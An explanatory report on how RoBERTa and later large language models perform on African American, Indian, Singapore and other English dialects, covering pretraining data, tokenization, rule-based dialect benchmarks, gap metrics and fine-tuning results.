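# Standard English in pretraining data and how language models handle other dialects

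## Dialects, standard English and what RoBERTa was trained on

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released in 2019, learned from about 160 gigabytes of English news, web pages, books and Wikipedia. Most of that text appears to be standard English, the edited written form used in schools and newspapers, and most of the research takes the American version as the standard. Many people, including speakers of African American, Indian and Singapore English, write by other rules, and models like RoBERTa tend to score lower on their text than on standard text with the same meaning. The training text is the most obvious possible cause, but this is hard to establish because several other parts of a model could produce the same difference.

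### Grammar outside the standard

A dialect, or variety, is a form of a language shared by a region or community, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and spelling habits. One example is African American English (AAE, also called AAVE or AAL), which *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) defines as a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans use.

The rules can be subtle. In AAE, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. Linguists call this the habitual "be". APiCS Online's *African American English*, a survey chapter in an atlas of language structures, gives "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a grammatical sentence, because pools are usually there from church to church. The sentence is ungrammatical with "that baptismal pool" as its subject, because a single pool is always in the same place.

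AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the linking verb "is" or "are". ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a collection of recorded examples, includes "He nice". Speakers do not drop "am", so "I coming over" is not AAE. In "I don't never have no problems", the three negatives together express a single "not".

In Indian English, "only" can follow the word it emphasises, so "I was there yesterday only" means "just yesterday". This example is from *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which trained a classifier to detect 22 dialect features. Colloquial Singapore English puts small particles at the end of a clause, as in "Inside tent can not see leh!" (quoted in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024). These particles come from Hokkien and Cantonese, according to *Universal Dependencies Parsing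 for Colloquial Singaporean English* (2017), and people write them mostly on social media and local forums.

Few features belong to one dialect alone. Questions that keep subject and verb in statement order, for example, occur in AAE ("What they was doing?"), Indian English ("what you are doing?") and, according to *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Singaporean English ("How much it will be?"). Demszky and colleagues therefore treat a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together, with each speaker using some of them some of the time. Individual features can be rare even in text from the dialect. The emphatic "only" appears 95 times in the roughly 19,000 utterances of spoken Indian English that the linguist Claudia Lange annotated, or about once in 200 utterances.

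### Register, misspelling and learner English

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dialect, which depends on who is writing, from register, which depends on the situation. Rap lyrics and kitchen-table conversation may both be AAE, but they are different registers, so training text with plenty of lyrics may still contain little ordinary conversation.

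Comparing a model's score on AAE tweets with its score on Wikipedia articles measures the difference between tweets and encyclopedias as well as the difference between dialects. To avoid this, researchers usually compare parallel pairs, two texts with the same meaning, one in dialect and one in standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) checked how closely such pairs match, using a model that scores similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. Standard texts and dialect versions made from them by a rule-based program scored above 0.98, which is expected because the rules change only a few words per sentence. Real AAE tweets and people's standard rewrites of them scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, so the meaning in real pairs is close but not identical.

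The spelling "buildin'" records a regular pronunciation, which ORAAL lists as common to all varieties of American English and more frequent in vernacular AAE. A misspelling such as "biulding" is a slip that the writer will probably not repeat. A model can learn "buildin'" from examples in a way it cannot learn a random typo, although automatic text cleaning may well treat both as noise.

Learner English is harder to separate from dialect. A German student's mistakes fade as the student improves, whereas a dialect feature stays because the people around the speaker use it too. Indian English is a borderline case. Sarkar, Mahinder and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *The Non-native Speaker Aspect*, call it the largest institutionalized second-language variety of English. Stringer (2015), in *Embedded Wh-Questions in L2 English in India*, argues that its colloquial register is a second-language variety,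 one part of a multilingual speaker's repertoire, while Sharma (2023), in *From deficit to dialect*, describes new English dialects in India and Singapore. The classification matters little for a language model, since "yesterday only" is equally rare in the training text either way, but it does affect what a test-writer marks as an error.

### How RoBERTa learns

RoBERTa learns in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labelled examples. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, took over the method of BERT, an earlier Google model with the same network design (a transformer). Software picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, a token being a word or a piece of one. It blanks out 80% of those, swaps 10% for random other tokens and leaves 10% alone. The model then assigns a probability to every possible token at each picked position, using the text on both sides, and training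 adjusts its parameters so that the original tokens become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

$M$ is the set of picked positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ the passage after blanking. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 in "Sue ___ singing" and "be" a probability of 0.001. The blank adds 0.9 to the sum if the writer wrote "is" and 6.9 if the writer wrote "be". If the writer dropped the copula, as in "Sue singing", there is no word to blank out, so the penalty comes from predicting the neighbouring words.

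Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Liu and colleagues measured perplexities of 3.7 to 4.0 for mid-sized models on text held out from their training set of books and Wikipedia. Perplexity depends on the kind of text, so these figures apply to novels and encyclopedia prose.

The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. For GLUE, a collection of nine English-understanding tests, Liu and colleagues made ten passes over each task's training examples. Those examples are also mostly standard English. Joshi and colleagues point out that the common English benchmarks consist primarily of the standard American variety.

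The models behind chatbots, such as GPT and Llama, learn by next-word prediction, in which the model predicts each token in the training text from only the tokens before it. In "She be telling people she eight", an example from APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, RoBERTa can use "telling" to predict a masked "be", while a next-word model has only "She" and any earlier text. The loss is again an average of $-\log p$, but the two tasks differ in difficulty, so masked and next-word perplexities are not comparable.

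### From words to tokens

Before either kind of model receives a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses byte-pair encoding, following OpenAI's GPT-2. This method starts from single bytes (single characters in plain English) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so common strings become single tokens and uncommon ones stay in pieces. In Yang's example, "building" can be a single token, while "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

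A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word, here 1 for the standard spelling and 3 for the other. The difference is much smaller across whole texts: Yang compared AAE tweets with their standard rewrites under several tokenizers, including GPT-2's, and found an average difference of 0.07 tokens per word. RoBERTa can encode any spelling, since any string can be broken down into bytes, but it may have to assemble the meaning of a dialect spelling from fragments that mostly occur elsewhere.

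### Five sources, 160 gigabytes

Liu and colleagues list five bodies of text and give a single size for the first two together.

| Source | Size | What it holds | Kind of English to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus and English Wikipedia | 16 GB | Self-published books, largely fiction; encyclopedia articles | Narrative with dialogue; edited explanatory prose |
| CC-News | 76 GB | 63 million news articles, crawled September 2016 to February 2019 | Edited journalism |
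| OpenWebText | 38 GB | Web pages whose links got at least three upvotes on Reddit | Mixed web writing |
| Stories | 31 GB | Web pages resembling the short narrative puzzles of a reasoning test | Story-like prose |

News makes up almost half of RoBERTa's training data. CC-News may include local vocabulary from papers in Mumbai or Singapore, but an editor would normally remove dialect grammar such as "yesterday only". OpenWebText looks like the most likely source of informal writing, though it contains the pages that Reddit users linked to and not the users' own comments. Deas and colleagues later classed about 0.03% of its documents as African American English. The Stories filter selects text that resembles sentences composed by test-writers, which is unlikely to favour dialect.

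The last column of the table is inferred from the type of source, because the data section of the RoBERTa paper doesn't discuss dialect. It gives no countries for the news articles, no information about who wrote any of the text, and no explanation of what the filtering of CC-News removed. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic language detection did worse on AAE than on other English, so a crawl that keeps only pages a detector recognises as English may lose some AAE.

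In their one experiment on the corpus, Liu and colleagues trained the large model for 100,000 steps twice, once on the 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia and once on all 160 gigabytes. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 89.0% to 89.3%. Training five times longer on the full corpus brought it to 90.2%. The bigger corpus was also more varied, and Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and diversity. MNLI is in standard English, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit for other dialects.

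### What the corpus could explain, and what else could

Write $S$ for a model's score on some task. Its dialect gap is

$$G = S_{\text{standard}} - S_{\text{dialect}}$$

measured on parallel pairs. The question about RoBERTa is how much $G$ would change if its developers had trained it on a corpus with a different share of dialect text and kept the tokenizer, the architecture, the number of parameters and the fine-tuning data as they were. That change is the corpus effect. The architecture effect is the change in $G$ from altering only the model's design. Both scores have to be on the table, because a gap can also shrink when the model gets worse at standard English.

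Grieve and colleagues offer a general reason to expect a corpus effect. A language model, they argue, is always a model of whatever variety its training text represents, so groups who are scarce in that text should get poorer service. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, gives the simple case of a model with only American text, which would be less likely to interpret the British "boot" as part of a car. This is an expectation from sociolinguistics and not a measurement, but the training objective supports it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens comes from dialect text, the loss over the whole corpus is

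$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{dialect}}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, cutting the loss on standard English by 0.001 reduces the total training loss about as much as cutting the loss on dialect text by 1. Frequent forms therefore dominate training, and rare forms get whatever capacity and training time is left.

A model may still learn a dialect well when that dialect has little weight in training. Most of the words in an AAE sentence are the same as in its standard counterpart, so much of what a model learns from news prose carries over, and a large network may have room for rare patterns without giving up common ones. The argument that low weight leads to poor learning is strongest for forms that conflict with the standard, such as the habitual "be", because the model learns from thousands of standard sentences to expect "is".

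The tokenizer is another possible explanation, as "buildin'" illustrates, but it is not fully independent of the shortage of dialect in training text. Its vocabulary comes from counting strings in a sample of text, so that shortage can affect the model before pretraining starts. Architecture could matter if one design handles unusual spellings or word order better than another. A small model also has fewer parameters for rare patterns than a large one. Fine-tuning could create a gap even after perfectly balanced pretraining, since the labelled examples tie each answer to cues in standard English. Chatbot developers add further training on human preferences, which Yang treats as a separate possible source of dialect bias. Finally, part of a measured gap may come from the test, if its pairs differ in meaning or register.

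RoBERTa is old and small by 2026 standards. Its large version has 355 million parameters, while the biggest version of Llama 3 that Yang tested has 70 billion, about two hundred times as many. Llama 3 and the other models Yang scored on reasoning tasks, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families, are also next-word models, unlike RoBERTa. RoBERTa is still useful for this question because its developers published the code, the trained model and a list of sources. For most large models, as Joshi and colleagues note, the makeup of the training text is unknown or hard to determine. RoBERTa is also small enough to retrain on a different corpus. The 100,000-step run of the large version took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors of 2019, and the 12-layer base version has only a little over a third as many parameters. Results from such a run may not hold for a next-word model two hundred times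 the size, with far more training text of every kind and a stage of preference training.

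## Testing RoBERTa and similar models on dialect text

Measuring RoBERTa's dialect gap requires dialect texts, a standard version of each, and a correct answer for every pair. The dialect texts can come from a program that rewrites an existing benchmark by rule, from native speakers who rewrite it by hand, or from existing online posts. Most published gaps for RoBERTa come from rule-based programs, which can convert a whole benchmark with very little effort. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that paired African American English data in general is still mostly synthetic.

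### Rewriting by rule

Most of the RoBERTa results come from two related programs, VALUE and Multi-VALUE. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines rules for 11 features of AAE with 1,988 word pairs extracted from tweets and filtered by hand. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) covers 189 grammatical features and 50 dialects but leaves out vocabulary.

VALUE first runs a parser, software that labels each word's part of speech and role in the sentence. It then uses its rules to search the labels for patterns. "My sister's friend didn't buy a ticket" matches three of the grammatical rules and one entry in the word list. Each row below starts from the result of the row above.

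| Rule | What sets it off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negated auxiliary | "didn't" is a helping verb with a negation | My sister's friend ain't buy a ticket |
| Negative concord | the negated verb has an indefinite object, "a ticket" | My sister's friend ain't buy no ticket |
| Null genitive | "sister" has a possessive ending | My sister friend ain't buy no ticket |
| Word list | "sister" has the variants "sista" and "sis" | My sista friend ain't buy no ticket |

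Suppose the original sentence comes second in an MNLI item, after "Only my sister bought a ticket." The correct label is entailment, meaning the second sentence follows from the first. Because the rules are supposed to preserve meaning, the AAE version can keep the same label without new annotation.

VALUE can put too many dialect features in a sentence because it deliberately makes as many changes as its rules allow, and Ziems and colleagues warn that the result may look exaggerated. Multi-VALUE applies its rules more selectively, using eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists rated how common each grammatical feature is in each variety of English. It applies a rule every time if the feature is obligatory, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% if it is rare. A sentence that could take three moderately common features would then get all three about 22% of the time.

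eWAVE's ratings are doubtful. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native linguists rated the same features again, and their ratings agreed with eWAVE's only 34% of the time. The linguists also found the output of rule-based rewriting exaggerated and often antiquated. One Irish English example, which a language model produced from eWAVE rules, contained "Thou have any tips". The linguists rated national varieties such as Australian, Indian and Philippine English, so the 34% figure doesn't directly cover AAE or Singapore English.

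Rewriting can also change the right answer. VALUE's word list turned "It was the right church" into "It was the rite church", and RoBERTa stopped labelling it a contradiction of "Oh, sorry, wrong church." Ziems and colleagues concede that the new sentence is unfairly ambiguous. Language models also make mistakes when they do the rewriting. *Trans-EnV* used one to convert six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English, following guidelines drawn from linguistic literature. Oh and colleagues found that one guideline illustrated a change of tense with "She visited the museum yesterday" becoming "She has visited the museum". The model learned from this to delete time expressions, which would ruin any question about when something happened.

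In CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the right label can depend on the dialect. For example, "She smart" is grammatical in AAE but not in standard English.

### Speakers' versions and natural text

Native speakers can catch such errors. For VALUE, three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. By majority vote they accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule, but all three agreed on only 58% to 85%. Speakers then built a "gold" test set by approving the program's sentence or writing their own. About four-fifths of the gold items for MNLI (3,489 of 4,419) are program sentences that a speaker approved.

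Sentences rewritten by hand also keep the subject and register of the original. Much of GLUE is news prose, and some of VALUE's annotators marked sentences as errors because they weren't used to seeing dialect in a newspaper. Rewriting can also change the tone without changing the facts. VALUE replaced "had cut her off" with "done cut her off", which one annotator said is what someone would say while getting angry about it.

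One check on such drift is to translate a text into the other dialect and back. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment labels that six language models gave to AAE posts and to their standard versions, then kept only the posts for which a model gave the original and the back-translated AAE text the same label. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between AAE and standard versions remained, so translation drift explained only a small part of it. The selection of pairs can also distort a test. *EnDive* (Gupta, 2025) removed translations that were nearly identical to the original. This makes the benchmark harder and probably overstates the gap on everyday text, where many sentences are the same in both dialects.

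Natural text avoids unnatural grammar, but samples from different dialects then differ in more than dialect. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain and had native speakers label them for sentiment and sarcasm. The Australian comments came from forums about Melbourne and politics, and some of the Indian ones came from a forum for Bollywood gossip. Annotators marked 42% of the Australian comments as sarcastic but only 13% of the Indian ones, and the Australian comments were twice as long on average. A model may therefore score lower on the Indian set because of the dialect, the topics or the shorter comments.

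It also matters who supplies the labels. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied emotion in 875 Los Angeles tweets, half of them dense in AAE features, and took the labels for that half only from African American AAE speakers. Among tweets labelled not angry, SpanEmo, an emotion classifier built on BERT, detected anger in 25% of the low-AAE tweets and 60% of the high-AAE ones. Annotators who didn't speak AAE found more disgust in the AAE tweets than its speakers did, and profanity influenced their labels more. If the test had used their labels, some of the classifier's errors would have counted as correct.

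### The gap, the ratio and the bootstrap

The dialect gap is the standard score minus the dialect score on parallel pairs. Some papers report the ratio of the two scores instead:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{dialect}}}{S_{\text{standard}}}$$

The relative drop is $1 - R$. A fall from 80 to 72 is a gap of 8 points, a ratio $R$ of 0.9 and a relative drop of 10%. Papers often use "%" for both points and relative drops, so it is safer to recompute them from the scores.

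Neither the gap nor the ratio between a model's Standard English and AAE scores shows whether the model has improved on either dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) further pretrained Qwen3-8B, a next-word model, on text from 18 varieties of English. The model's score fell from 68.4 to 59.1 on GLUE and from 56.1 to 50.3 on the AAE version. The gap shrank from 12.3 points to 8.8 and the ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so both measures look better even though the model did 5.8 points worse on AAE. Reports of a gap should therefore always include both raw scores.

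A small gap may also be due to chance. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary with a different sample of test items. In an invented test of 1,000 pairs, a model gets both versions right in 870 pairs, only the standard version in 30, only the dialect version in 10 and neither in 90. It scores 90% on standard text and 88% on dialect, a gap of 2 points. The bootstrap draws 1,000 pairs at random from this set, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes the gap for that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the 95% confidence interval, here about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

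Pairing narrows the interval because a hard item is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. With 1,000 standard items and 1,000 unrelated dialect items, the same scores would give an interval from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. The bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs, so researchers also train the model several times from different random starting points. If test questions come in conversations, as in the question-answering test below, the bootstrap should also resample whole conversations, since an early mistake can cause later ones.

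### Seven GLUE tasks in African American English

For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the standard-English training data of seven GLUE tasks and tested it on the standard items, the versions their program had rewritten, and the gold sets. Each score in the table is an average over three training runs. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with human judgments, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracy in percent.

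| Task | What the model decides | Standard | Rewritten AAE | Gold AAE | Gap, standard minus rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.3 | 55.6 | none | 0.7 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 0.8 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 1.4 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 1.4 |
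| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 2.2 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are about one or two points. Ziems and colleagues quote drops of 1.5% for SST-2 and 0.9% for QNLI, but these compare two models on the same AAE test, one of them trained on AAE as well as standard text. The gaps between standard and dialect text are the larger figures in the table. On RTE the model scored 1.4 points higher on AAE, which Ziems and colleagues attribute to the task's small size (about 2,500 training examples). That result is a reason not to read much into a gap of 0.7 points on another task.

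The error rate on SST-2 rose from 5.4% on the original reviews to 7.6% on their AAE versions. This is only about two percentage points, but it means about 40% more errors.

The gold scores are slightly lower than the rewritten ones on every task that has them, so the gap does not come from the program writing sentences that no speaker would accept. However, the gold sets contain only some of the test items, while the standard column covers all of them, so part of the extra drop may come from the choice of items.

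Ziems and colleagues also tested a version with the grammar rules but not the word list. Grammar accounted for 1.4 of the 2.2 points on SST-2 and 0.8 of the 1.4 on QNLI, so new vocabulary is only part of the difficulty. To find the hardest features, they applied one rule at a time to MNLI and counted how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Negative concord did so in 6.9% of 625 cases, word substitutions in 5.9% of 4,902, and uninflected verbs in 2.9% of 1,526. Negative inversion ("Won't nothing be enough") had the highest rate, 9.1%, but that was one error in eleven cases.

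The most common mistake with negative concord was labeling a neutral pair a contradiction, for example when "not see a resemblance" became "not see no resemblance". The model may have learned from its standard fine-tuning examples to treat an extra "no" as a sign of contradiction.

These counts leave out wrong answers that became right. Word substitutions alone made about 290 correct answers wrong, which would lower accuracy by 3 points on a test of 9,682 items, but the overall MNLI gap is only 0.8 points. Unless the rules interact in unexpected ways, many other answers must have changed from wrong to right, so RoBERTa's answers were less stable under the rewriting than the gap alone would indicate.

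### Question answering in five dialects

Multi-VALUE used a harder test, CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a short passage, and later questions often refer back to earlier ones. Ziems and colleagues rewrote the questions in dialect but left the passages in standard English, as if a dialect speaker were asking about a standard text. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on the original questions, scored 81.8 on standard English.

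| Dialect of the questions | F1 | Gap in points | Drop as published | Drop as share of standard score | F1 after fine-tuning on that dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 81.5 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 81.5 |
| Appalachian English | 79.1 | 2.7 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 81.8 |
| Urban AAE | 76.6 | 5.2 | 6.7% | 6.4% | 81.1 |
| Indian English | 76.1 | 5.7 | 7.5% | 7.0% | 80.3 |
| Singapore English | 68.8 | 13.0 | 18.9% | 15.9% | 80.2 |

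The published percentages are drops relative to the dialect score, which is an unusual denominator. For Singapore English, the 13.0-point drop is 18.9% of the dialect score of 68.8, but 15.9% of the standard score. In the same study's results for database queries and translation, the drops are divided by the standard score, so the percentages can't be compared across tasks without recalculation. Every drop except the one for Chicano English was statistically significant at the 5% level in a paired bootstrap test.

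Speakers of Chicano English and Indian English checked the questions that the program had rewritten into their dialects. They accepted 83% of the Chicano English questions and 66% of the Indian English ones, and they corrected or removed the program's mistakes. On the corrected Indian English set, RoBERTa scored 77.7, so the gap with Standard English was 4.1 points instead of 5.7. The uncorrected questions had overstated the gap by more than a third. The Chicano English score hardly changed (81.6).

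Singapore English, which has by far the largest gap, has no such check. The 72 people who validated the rules came from ten dialect groups, none of them Singaporean, and only one of the 72 spoke urban AAE. Many of the Singapore rules also apply to other dialects and passed validation there. But Ziems and colleagues attribute much of the Singapore drop to two rules, and nobody validated one of them, the use of "one" to close a relative clause, as in "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat." If the program exaggerates Singapore English as much as it does Indian English, the true gap is nearer 9 points than 13.

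### Why some drops are larger

The number of questions a program changes is an obvious factor. Multi-VALUE altered 22% of the CoQA questions for Chicano English and 85% for Indian English. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) applied the same rules to its own tests and reports that they changed almost every Singapore English entry.

Distance from standard English explains some of the ranking. Ziems and colleagues listed the features of each dialect with their frequencies and added up the differences from colloquial American English. Chicano English scored 0.14, about half the distance of Singapore English, Indian English or urban AAE. Those three are about equally distant, but the gap for Singapore English is more than twice as large as for the other two, so some features evidently lower performance more than others. The second feature that Ziems and colleagues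 blame is the omission of prepositions, which removes information that a question-answering model may need.

Token counts don't explain the ranking either. Indian and Singapore English have the largest drops, but Yang found that text rewritten by rule into these dialects takes fewer tokens than the standard original, whereas text rewritten into AAE, Appalachian or Chicano English takes more.

The effect of dialect depends on the task, because some answers stay the same when the grammar changes. A film review that contains "terrible" is still negative if its verb forms change. In CoQA, misunderstanding a reference in one question can lead to a wrong answer to the next, and a translation depends on every word. The Multi-VALUE study also tested NLLB, a translation model. With Singapore English as input, the 615-million-parameter version's score for English to German fell from 39.6 to 22.3 on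 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. T5-3B, a model that turned questions into database queries, fell from 71.7% to 60.7% correct. A mismatch between a dialect question and a standard English passage can't explain that drop, because a database contains no standard English prose.

The rules used to rewrite text into a dialect can greatly change the measured gap, even when the model, task and dialect stay the same. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) tested RoBERTa-base on GLUE rewritten into AAE by Multi-VALUE, which has 118 rules for urban AAE where VALUE has 11. The gap on MNLI was 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 under VALUE, and the gap on QQP was 7.1 points, compared with 1.4. The training set-ups also differed, but the comparison shows why none of these figures should be treated as "the" AAE gap.

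In Held and colleagues' test, the model scored an average of 8.8 points lower on AAE than on Standard English across seven tasks. This average is misleading because most of the gap came from CoLA. The CoLA score fell from 58.3 to 14.1 because the model judged AAE grammar by the Standard English rules it had been trained to apply. The average gap over the other six tasks was 2.9 points.

### What fine-tuning on dialect data recovered

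Both benchmarks can also produce training data. The last column of the question-answering table gives the score after Ziems and colleagues rewrote CoQA's training questions into a dialect and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. This raised the Singapore English score from 68.8 to 80.2, recovering 11.4 of the 13 points lost. It recovered 4.5 of 5.2 points for AAE and 4.2 of 5.7 for Indian English. A single model trained on a mixture of all the rules averaged 80.0 across standard English and the five dialects, up from 77.3, but scored 1.2 points lower on standard English. On SST-2, one of VALUE's tasks, training on standard and AAE data together raised the AAE score from 92.4 to 93.9 and left the standard score nearly unchanged at 94.8.

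In the Multi-VALUE experiments, training RoBERTa on Appalachian questions alone raised its AAE score from 76.6 to 79.6, closing more than half of the gap with its Standard English score. Appalachian English shares features with AAE, which may fully explain the gain, but RoBERTa may also have become less dependent on exact standard wording in general.

The experiment can't establish that RoBERTa's problem was a lack of dialect text, because training on thousands of rewritten questions would raise the score under any of three explanations. Pretraining may not have taught RoBERTa the forms of Singapore English it needed, in which case the rewritten questions would teach them. Pretraining may instead have taught it enough, but fine-tuning on standard questions made its answers depend on standard wording, and the rewritten questions would reduce that dependence. Or the tokenizer may split dialect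 text awkwardly, which would do less harm once the model had trained on the resulting strings.

Another reason for caution is that the same program wrote the training and test questions, so a model could learn to undo that program's rules. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured how much this can matter in an experiment on Korean dialects. Han trained a language model on dialect text generated by rules and reported its improvement as a share of the improvement from real dialect text. On a measure that counts regional words, the share was 91.8%. When Han withheld a fifth of the regional words from the rules and scored the model on those words, the share fell to 8.1%. Measures that didn't depend on the word list hardly changed.

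CoQA scores answers rather than counting dialect words, so the English results should suffer less from this problem. The Indian English questions that people corrected offer only a partial test, because they also began as program output. Training on rule-made Indian English raised RoBERTa's score on them from 77.7 to 80.5. This closed 68% of the gap with Standard English, compared with 74% on the uncorrected questions, so most of the gain remained after human correction.

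Adapters, which are small sets of extra layers, can reach a similar result with less training because the rest of the model stays unchanged. For TADA, Held and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs per dialect to train an adapter that makes RoBERTa's internal representation of a dialect sentence match that of the standard one. Each dialect's adapter is then used for every task. The adapters raised the average AAE score by 2.8 points and the Singapore score by 3.9, but Indian and Nigerian English gained less than half a point. Most of the AAE gain came from CoLA, and the other six tasks improved by 0.75 points on average. *DADA* (2023) trained a separate adapter for each linguistic rule and combined them to suit a dialect.

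Held and colleagues found nearly the same AAE gap with full fine-tuning (8.9 points) as with small adapters (8.8 points), and inferred that the gap lies largely in the pretrained model. The inference is weak because both methods learned from the same labelled standard-English data and could have picked up the same dependence on standard wording. Most of both gaps also comes from CoLA, whose labels favour standard grammar.

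### Newer encoders

RoBERTa and BERT are encoders, models that read a whole text at once to classify it. Tests of more recent encoders on dialect text are scarce. Even BESSTIE, which Srirag and colleagues published in 2025, used six encoders from 2018 to 2020, including RoBERTa-large. It also tested three next-word models, which did worse overall than the encoders. Across all nine models, the average F1 for sentiment in Google reviews was 0.94 for Australian, 0.86 for British and 0.64 for Indian English. The reviews differ between countries, so the 0.30 difference between Australian and Indian English is not a dialect gap in the sense defined above.

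Painter and colleagues used a newer encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, to classify texts as Australian, Indian or British English, with an F1 of 0.77. A model can do this by spotting a few typical words, so the result doesn't show whether it understands the three varieties equally well. Researchers have since mostly tested chat models, for example with ReDial, a set of reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote by hand.

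## The dialect gap in current large models

Today's chat models are far larger than RoBERTa, and their developers also train them to follow instructions and work through problems step by step, but the dialect gap remains. Researchers tested two groups of models on the ReDial problems, one in 2024 and one in 2026, and every model scored lower on AAE than on standard English. Strong models now score about 3 or 4 points lower on AAE, but they make so few errors on standard English that this can mean a third more wrong answers.

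### Problems that AAE speakers rewrote

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built ReDial from seven existing benchmarks. It has 1,216 pairs of prompts, each with a Standard English prompt and an AAE version. About a quarter ask for a short Python program, another quarter are school mathematics problems, 30% test logic, and the rest are planning questions, such as how long a job takes when some steps can run at the same time. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the standard prompts, and those with a computer science background handled the programming tasks. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked, with help from GPT-4o, that they kept the essential information.

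When Lin and colleagues put the questions directly to models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the average pass rate was 59.7% on standard English and 52.9% on AAE. The 6.8-point gap is a relative drop of 11%, though they report it as 10%. The pass rate fell most on planning questions, from 30.2% to 21.2%.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, narrowed the dialect gap for some models and not others. It cut GPT-4o's gap between standard English and AAE from 11.6 points to 4.3, but GPT-4's gap grew from 6.7 points to 11.5 (70.6% on standard English and 59.0% on AAE, a relative drop of 16%). Without chain-of-thought, planning questions accounted for about 9 of GPT-4o's 11.6 points, though they are only a fifth of the test. Its score on them fell from 78.3% on standard English to 31.2% on AAE. A planning answer depends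 on every duration and every ordering rule, so one misreading can make it wrong.

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had a gap of 2.6 points, smaller than that of GPT-4o or GPT-4 but still statistically significant. Within the Llama 3 family, the larger model had the larger gap, at 6.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The 0.9-point gap was the only one in the study that was not statistically significant. The smaller model solved under half of the problems in either dialect, so its score had less room to fall.

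Lin and colleagues also told models to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. This generally raised scores on both the AAE and standard versions, but models still scored lower on AAE prompts with the instruction than on standard prompts without it. The replies were also longer, so they would cost AAE speakers more.

### The control with misspelled text

The AAE prompts are harder for models to predict. Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on the standard prompts and 17.5 on the AAE ones. To test whether this alone explained the gap, Lin and colleagues replaced, deleted and added characters and words in the standard prompts until their perplexity passed that of the AAE versions. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still scored higher on the altered prompts than on AAE prompts of similar perplexity. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest of the three models in this test, showed no such difference.

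So AAE reduced the larger models' performance more than noise with the same perplexity did. Matching by perplexity is a limited control, though, because perplexity is an average. A typo in "apples" leaves the structure of a question intact, while the AAE versions often rephrase the instruction itself. In one, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up". GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and didn't recognize "python_function" as the name it had to give the function. Some of the gap may therefore come from the AAE prompts stating the task less explicitly.

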